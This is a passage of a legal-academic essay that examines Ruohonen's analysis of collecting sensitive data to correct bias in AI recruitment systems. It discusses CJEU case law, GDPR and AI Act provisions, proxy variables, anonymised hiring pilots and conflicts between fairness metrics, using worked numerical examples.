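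The CJEU's ruling in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) (C-184/20), which Ruohonen does not cite, gives his verdict firmer support. It concerned a Lithuanian law on publishing public officials' declarations of interests online. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, the declarations named the official's partner, which could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. The Court held that such data are sensitive. According to Pinsent Masons' *Data attributes revealing sensitive personal data can be 'special category' data*, data qualify if someone can work out the trait by comparison or deduction. A company that infers ethnic origin from photographs is doing this deliberately, so it cannot argue that it holds only ordinary pictures.

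The ruling does not decide whether the exception for public data applies. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court asked whether the person had intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. People who publish their face have not published the company's label, which is a guess about their ethnic origin, although one could argue that they have published whatever their face visibly shows.

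Wrong guesses also weaken the test. In the earlier example, a system shortlists 30% of majority and 24% of minority applicants. If the groups are equally large and one guess in five is wrong for each, the measured gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to 3.6, and the company needs about 2,400 people per group, instead of about 855, to detect it as reliably. The company would then have to justify using far more people's data to make up for its inaccurate method.

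Ruohonen also overlooks a ban in the AI Act. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) has prohibited systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race. The ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric data sets, such as images. If the company uses software to sort the faces, it may therefore comply with the AI Act only if it acquired the photographs lawfully under the GDPR.

### Alternatives that someone finds later

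The developers of a recruitment system for a large government agency collect sensitive data to correct a bias. Academic researchers later publish a study showing that census data and related archives would have been enough. Ruohonen suggests that this could establish after the fact that the developers did not comply with condition (a), which allows the use of sensitive data only as a last resort. He adds that it is not yet clear how the rule will work in practice.

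Ruohonen does not say from what point in time to judge necessity. If later discoveries counted, a provider could never be sure that it had complied, because someone might later invent a better method. If only a provider's actual knowledge counted, providers would benefit from not looking for alternatives. A reasonable standard is what a competent provider could have established when it processed the data. Condition (f) fits this standard because it requires the provider to record why the processing was strictly necessary, and a provider can only record reasons that it has. *EDPS v SRB* offers weaker support, because the Court tied the duty to inform people to the time of collection but was not ruling on necessity.

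The processing must also remain necessary for as long as it continues. If the study appeared while the developers still held the records, they would have to switch to the other data and delete the records, even if they had collected them lawfully. In Ruohonen's example the census data already existed, so the dispute would be over whether a competent provider would have found them and seen that they were effective. A careful, documented search would help the provider in any case. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court held that authorities may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement, so a provider that had searched carefully might avoid a fine even if an authority found that it had not needed the data.

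Ruohonen's statement that neither alternative is personal data is true of anonymised data by definition, but not of all synthetic data. The EDPB warns in its draft on anonymisation that synthetic data can still allow inferences about real people. It proposes three criteria, and considers data safely anonymous if they meet all of them:

- No record contains a unique combination of values that relates to one individual.
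- Nobody can link the records to other data about the same individual.
- Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about an individual from the data.

If the data fail one of these, the controller has to analyse them further before it can treat them as anonymous.

For the last criterion, the EDPB compares A(D), the data that a process A generates from the original records D, with A(D′), the data it generates from the same records without one person. If someone can infer a trait of that person equally well from both, the inference comes from general patterns in the population. If the inference works only with A(D), it depends on that person's record. Suppose D contains 500 applicants, only one of whom is a marine engineer from a particular village. If the generator copies this combination into a synthetic record, along with the engineer's religion, a neighbour who knows about the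 application could learn the religion from it. The generator could not have copied these details from D′, which leaves out the engineer's record.

Even when synthetic data meet all three criteria, the GDPR still applies to the step that creates them because, as the EDPB points out, producing anonymous data from personal data is itself processing. Anonymous data can also become personal again as identification techniques improve. The draft, which the EDPB may still revise, supports van Bekkum's caution about synthetic data over Ruohonen's general statement. Synthetic records that reveal a real applicant's religion are themselves sensitive data, so they cannot serve as the alternative that condition (a) requires.

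### Who decides whether a developer complies

These verdicts are arguments about invented facts, and Ruohonen cites no decision in which an authority or court ruled on bias correction. He later addressed the limits of such arguments in *A Rapid Review Regarding the Concept of Legal Requirements in Requirements Engineering* (Ruohonen, 2025), which examined 21 papers on how engineers deal with legal requirements. He puts "validation" in quotation marks because regulators, and possibly the courts after them, will decide whether a system meets a legal requirement. Engineers can test whether their software deletes a record on time, but not whether a court would consider the record strictly necessary.

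In the same review, Ruohonen regrets having called legal requirements "non-negotiable" in earlier work, because he had also stressed that engineers may need to argue that they comply. His six cases are therefore most useful as objections that a developer should be ready to answer. For sensitive data, the developer would mainly have to answer to the data protection authorities, which the EDPB and EDPS consider primarily competent to supervise Article 4a.

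An EDPB legal officer said in 2026 that the forthcoming joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR would cover bias detection and include concrete examples, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. Developers could rely on those examples more safely than on Ruohonen's, although the guidelines would not bind the courts.

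## Proxy variables and fairness metrics

In Ruohonen's last case, the developers of a recruitment system collect no sensitive data and keep other data to a minimum. The system still discriminates because an ordinary variable acts as a proxy for a protected trait. If an ethnic minority lives mostly in certain suburbs, a home address partly reveals ethnic origin, and a name may reveal it too. Ruohonen thinks it is generally unclear how developers should deal with this, but he suggests two remedies.

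In a hypothetical example, an employer receives 1,000 applications, 800 from an ethnic majority and 200 from a minority. Half of the applicants from district A belong to the minority, compared with 6% of those from elsewhere. The system has learned from past decisions to prefer people from outside district A, so it shortlists 10% of the applicants from the district and 30% of the rest.

| | Majority | Minority |
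|---|---|---|
| Applicants from district A | 160 | 160 |
| Shortlisted from district A (10%) | 16 | 16 |
| Applicants from elsewhere | 640 | 40 |
| Shortlisted from elsewhere (30%) | 192 | 12 |
| Shortlisted in total | 208 of 800 (26%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |

The system does not use ethnic origin, and within each district it shortlists both groups at the same rate. Minority applicants still have about half the majority's chance of being shortlisted, because 80% of them live in district A, compared with 20% of the majority.

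Suppose also that the training data represent the applicant population perfectly. Ruohonen defines bias as an unrepresentative sample, so by his definition these data are not biased, and his own last case falls outside the definition. The definition suggests collecting more data as a remedy, but that would not work here, because another 10,000 records of the same kind would only confirm the pattern the system has already learned.

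The cause is in the past decisions. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) discusses a real system with a similar fault, a CV-screening tool that Amazon developed but says it never used. The tool penalised signs that an applicant was a woman, such as attendance at a women's college. Weerts and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Past hiring decisions may have measured women's ability badly, or they may have reflected a real shortage of suitable women because society had discouraged women from technical careers. A larger sample of the same decisions would not correct either problem.

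Standards bodies also use a broader concept of bias than Ruohonen does. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), a European technical report on bias in AI, lists statistical bias under data bias and societal bias under human cognitive biases.

### Searching for proxies

One of Ruohonen's remedies is for developers to collect data on every trait that a country's equality law protects and correlate these traits with all the other variables in the system. They would then drop or adjust the correlated variables and delete the sensitive data. In the example, they would find a correlation of about 0.51 between living in district A and belonging to the minority.

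Ruohonen thinks this would "certainly conflict" with data minimisation, the GDPR principle that limits personal data to what the purpose requires. He is right that collecting every trait as a precaution would conflict with it. But a provider with a specific reason to suspect ethnic bias could run the same check on ethnic origin alone, if it met the conditions of Article 4a, including strict necessity.

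The remedy also has technical weaknesses. If developers drop the address, the system may recover much of the same information from an applicant's school or commuting time. Checking variables one at a time can also miss combinations, because a school and a first job may each correlate weakly with ethnic origin but together predict it well.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a test that can find such combinations. Developers first calculate how much each variable contributed to each of the system's decisions. They then train a second model to predict the applicant's protected trait from these contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the variables contribute differently to decisions about different groups, even if the system shortlists those groups at equal rates. But the developers need to know some applicants' ethnic origin to train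 the second model, so this test does not avoid the GDPR problem.

### Anonymised recruitment

Ruohonen's alternative is anonymised recruitment, in which applicants leave out details that could lead to discrimination. He writes that such practices have reduced discrimination, particularly in the early stages of recruitment, and cites one study, *Anonymous résumés* (Lacroux and Martin Lacroux, 2019). In it, 1,031 recruiters assessed application forms that varied in the applicant's profile (white, Moroccan, overweight or of normal build) and the quality of the CV, including experience and spelling errors. Anonymity neutralised discrimination against overweight applicants, but recruiters rated anonymous forms more severely overall. The abstract reports no similar benefit for Moroccan applicants, whose situation is closer to Ruohonen's case.

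A pilot in Helsinki gives him better support. From February to December 2020, the city hid applicants' names, addresses, ages, language skills and educational institutions from hiring managers until they had chosen whom to interview. The pilot covered 13 job titles, with 99 openings and 2,773 applicants. In *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola (2023) compare these jobs with others in the city before and during the pilot. They estimate that anonymity eliminated the hiring gap between applicants with foreign and Finnish names, and find no effect on how long new employees stayed or what they earned. The pilot led to only 62 hires, so the result needs confirmation elsewhere. It also left out jobs such as nursing, where the city struggled to find staff.

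Other experiments have had different results. In France, the public employment service anonymised CVs for a random selection of firms that had volunteered. According to *Unintended effects of anonymous résumés* (2015), these firms became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. One explanation is that the volunteers already favoured such candidates and could no longer identify them. Kanninen and colleagues therefore stress that Helsinki made anonymity compulsory for the selected jobs. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, also warns that recruiters may start to discriminate on other characteristics once they cannot see the applicant's identity. They would then be using proxies, much as software does.

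More recent Dutch evidence concerns objective hiring procedures more generally. According to Radboud University, Lieselotte Blommaert and Marcel Coenders studied over 7,000 applicants between 2015 and 2018 and found convincing signs that such procedures work.

All these studies concern human recruiters, who may react to a name. In the invented example, removing names would change nothing because the system uses addresses. Helsinki's stricter version, which also hid addresses, would close the gap if no other variable acted as a proxy.

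Ruohonen concludes that developers can correct a bias without collecting sensitive data. Anonymity may prevent discrimination without such data, but an employer still has to check whether it worked. The researchers in Helsinki checked this by having an assistant classify names as Nordic or non-Nordic. An employer that inferred ethnic origin from names would probably be processing sensitive data, given the Court's broad reading of that term in C-184/20.

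### Two fairness metrics

A fairness metric is a formula that compares a system's outcomes or errors between groups. Demographic parity requires the system to select the same share of each group:

P(shortlisted | majority) = P(shortlisted | minority)

Equal opportunity requires it to select the same share of the qualified people in each group:

P(shortlisted | qualified, majority) = P(shortlisted | qualified, minority)

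Now suppose that 260 majority and 35 minority applicants are qualified, and that everyone on the shortlist is among them. The system has shortlisted 208 of the 260 and 28 of the 35, which is 80% in both cases. Equal opportunity therefore holds, although demographic parity fails.

The two metrics conflict because 32.5% of majority applicants are qualified, compared with 17.5% of minority applicants. When a system shortlists only qualified people, its selection rate for a group equals the group's share of qualified applicants multiplied by the proportion of them it shortlists. This is 0.325 × 0.8 = 0.26 for the majority and 0.175 × 0.8 = 0.14 for the minority. If the system shortlists the same proportion of qualified applicants from each group, the selection rates can be equal only if both groups have the same share of qualified applicants or nobody is shortlisted.

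Other metrics divide in the same way:

| Metric | What it compares | Majority | Minority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share shortlisted | 26% | 14% | Fails |
| Conditional demographic parity | Share shortlisted within each district | 10% and 30% | 10% and 30% | Holds |
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 80% | 80% | Holds |
| Equalised odds | The same, plus the share of unqualified applicants shortlisted | 80% and 0% | 80% and 0% | Holds |
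| Equal calibration, applied to rejections | Share of rejected applicants who are qualified | 8.8% | 4.1% | Fails |

The results of conditional demographic parity depend heavily on the developer's assumptions. If the developer treats the district as a legitimate reason for selection, the whole gap disappears from the results. Weerts and colleagues find similar assumptions in the other metrics. Someone who chooses demographic parity assumes that recorded differences in qualification should not affect who benefits, while someone who chooses equalised odds accepts those differences as they stand.

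### What EU equality law would condemn

To decide the case, a court would first ask whether the address rule discriminates directly or indirectly, rather than choose one of these metrics. Weerts and colleagues explain that the Court of Justice has treated the use of a proxy as direct discrimination if the proxy is inseparable from a protected ground, as pregnancy is from sex (*Dekker*). In *Jyske Finans*, it did not consider country of birth inseparable from ethnic origin. Since half of the applicants from district A belong to the majority, the address rule would almost certainly count as indirect discrimination, which an employer can justify.

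The claimant would then have to show that the rule puts the minority at a particular disadvantage. EU law sets no threshold for this. In *Kalliri*, the Court found that a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits, which excluded far more women than men, created such a disadvantage. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a requirement of two years' employment, and the Court said the women's share did not appear considerably smaller.

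Which case shows the larger disparity can depend on whether success rates or failure rates are compared. Women's success rate in *Seymour-Smith* was 89% of men's, while the minority's rate in the example is 54% of the majority's. The American "four-fifths rule", which flags ratios below 80%, would flag only the example. But the disparity in failure rates is larger in *Seymour-Smith*, where women were 1.38 times as likely as men to fail the requirement. Minority applicants in the example are 1.16 times as likely as majority applicants to miss the shortlist. A court would probably still find a particular disadvantage in the example, since the minority's chance of success is about half the majority's.

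To justify the address rule, the employer would then have to show that it is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim. The equal opportunity result would help because it suggests that the system does not overlook qualified minority applicants more often than other qualified applicants. But it would not show that the employer needs to use addresses. If a skills test could identify qualified applicants just as well with less disadvantage to the minority, the employer would have to use the test.

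In this example, however, a perfect skills test would shortlist all 260 and all 35, and the minority's selection rate would still be 54% of the majority's. The employer could argue that the gap comes from qualifications, not addresses. Advocate General Kokott's opinion in *YS v NK*, which Weerts and colleagues discuss, gives this argument some support. She thought a measure needed less justification if its unequal effect reflected existing economic inequality without making it worse.

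This defence depends on who decided which applicants were qualified. If the figures come from managers who underrated minority applicants, the true number of qualified minority applicants might be 65, the same share as in the majority. The system would then have found only 28 of 65, or 43%, compared with 80% for the majority, and would fail equal opportunity as well. Weerts and colleagues warn that accuracy on such data is a poor measure of how well a system works.

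The gap between the 26% and 14% selection rates would therefore probably require the employer to justify its system. The two 80% rates could support that justification if the employer measured qualifications soundly, but neither result would settle the case. If the employer could not explain why it used addresses, a court could find the rule unlawful even though the system satisfied equal opportunity.

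### Correcting the gap lawfully

Equality law also restricts how a developer may correct a gap. To raise the minority's shortlisting rate to 26% in the example, the system would have to shortlist 52 minority applicants. If only 35 are qualified, at least 17 of those shortlisted would be unqualified. The system could instead cut the majority's rate to 14%, but this would remove 96 qualified people from the shortlist without helping anyone. The Court held in *Milkova* and *Cresco* that equal treatment requires giving the disadvantaged group the same advantages as the favoured one.

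Ruohonen does not specify what he means by "adjusting" a correlated variable. It could mean no longer using addresses, which treats everyone alike, or raising only minority applicants' scores, which gives them a preference. A court may treat such a preference as positive action, a measure to compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected trait. In *Kalanke*, the Court of Justice rejected automatic preferences even between equally qualified candidates.

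Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that this comparison is often mistaken because it assumes the original scores were neutral. If managers failed to recognise 30 qualified minority applicants, raising those applicants' scores corrects an error and helps the employer avoid discrimination, but if the scores were accurate, the same adjustment looks more like a quota. A developer therefore needs to know why a gap exists before choosing a remedy.

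### Formalists and theorists

Ruohonen divides the field into formalists and theorists, citing Ben Green's 2022 article *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*. The title refers to conflicts between metrics, such as the conflict described above. He sides with the theorists, but his definition of bias suits the formalists' mathematical approach. A developer can check whether a sample is representative by comparing it with population figures, without asking whether the decisions recorded in it were just.

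He also avoids the question of metrics by assuming that his developers have already detected a bias, which requires some measure of it. In the example, a developer using demographic parity would find a bias, while one using equal opportunity would find none and would have no reason to collect data to correct it. The choice of metric therefore affects whether sensitive data are strictly necessary, and most of Ruohonen's analysis depends on that question.

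Weerts and colleagues conclude that no single metric or threshold can establish legal compliance, because courts weigh the aims and context of each case and rarely rely on statistics. They recommend that developers explain why a particular distribution of benefits and burdens is right in its context, but they do not give engineers a test to run. Their account complements Ruohonen's work on which data developers may use by examining what developers should look for.

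### Several traits at once

Ruohonen's criticism of two-group comparisons also applies to the example, because a system can treat people with a certain combination of traits badly without showing a gap between groups on any single trait.

In another invented case, 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the system shortlists 30 older men, 30 younger women, 10 older women and 10 younger men. The selection rate is 20% for men, women, older applicants and younger applicants alike. Separate tests for age and gender would find no disparity, although older women are shortlisted at a third of the rate of older men.

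EU law may not help the older women. In *Parris*, the Court held that there could be no combined discrimination on grounds of age and sexual orientation if the claimant could not prove discrimination on either ground alone. Weerts and colleagues note that the Court may have dealt with age and disability together implicitly in other cases, but it has not expressly recognised intersectional discrimination. Kristof Meding also treats the status of intersectional discrimination as an open question in *It's complicated*.

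Such discrimination is also hard to measure when groups are small. If a system's true selection rate for a group of ten people is 26%, it will still shortlist none of them about one time in twenty. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* therefore recommends statistical tests that take group size into account, instead of one fixed threshold for every group. These tests reduce false alarms, but a developer may still be unable to tell from the data whether the system treats a very small group fairly.

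### The AI Act and technical standards

The AI Act does not specify a metric either. Ruohonen concentrates on the duty in Article 10(2) to examine data for bias, while Meding compares it with the Act's other duties for high-risk systems:

- Article 9 requires providers to identify and manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, which include discrimination.
- Article 11 and Annex IV require them to document the metrics they use to measure potentially discriminatory impacts.
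- Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output, but probably does not oblige anyone to use a fairness metric.
- Article 15(4), the duty on feedback loops, covers biased outputs, but only in systems that keep learning after launch.

Meding points out that the Act does not define bias and that Article 10 concerns data sets, not outputs, so output metrics such as the 26% and 14% selection rates do not apply directly. This matters less when the training data contain past hiring decisions, because a provider that knows applicants' ethnic origin can look for the same gap in those records. Meding also warns of "fairness hacking", in which developers choose the metric that makes their system look fair. In the example, a provider could report equal opportunity and omit demographic parity.

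Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a system that follows such a standard is presumed to conform with the AI Act once the Commission has accepted the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. No harmonised standard on bias exists yet, but *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute DIN, lists a draft, prEN 18283, dated November 2026.

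The draft is broader in scope than both Ruohonen's definition and Meding's reading of Article 10. It covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias that results from algorithm design choices. It includes bias that the provider and deployer consider "unwanted" according to their own specification of the system. That could leave them considerable freedom to decide what to test for, whereas equality law applies whether or not they consider a bias unwanted.

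The draft, prEN 18283, could become a standard fairly quickly, but the timing is uncertain. The European standards bodies announced an exceptional procedure for AI standards in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, they can skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. The timing is uncertain because they still put the quality management standard to a vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*.

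Until a standard is in place, providers must turn general duties into specific checks themselves. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) propose a list of such checks in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* because they found no complete, shared one. A finished standard could make these checks more consistent, but its presumption of conformity would cover only the AI Act. An applicant from district A could still sue the employer under equality law, and the court would have to assess the disadvantage and its justification itself.
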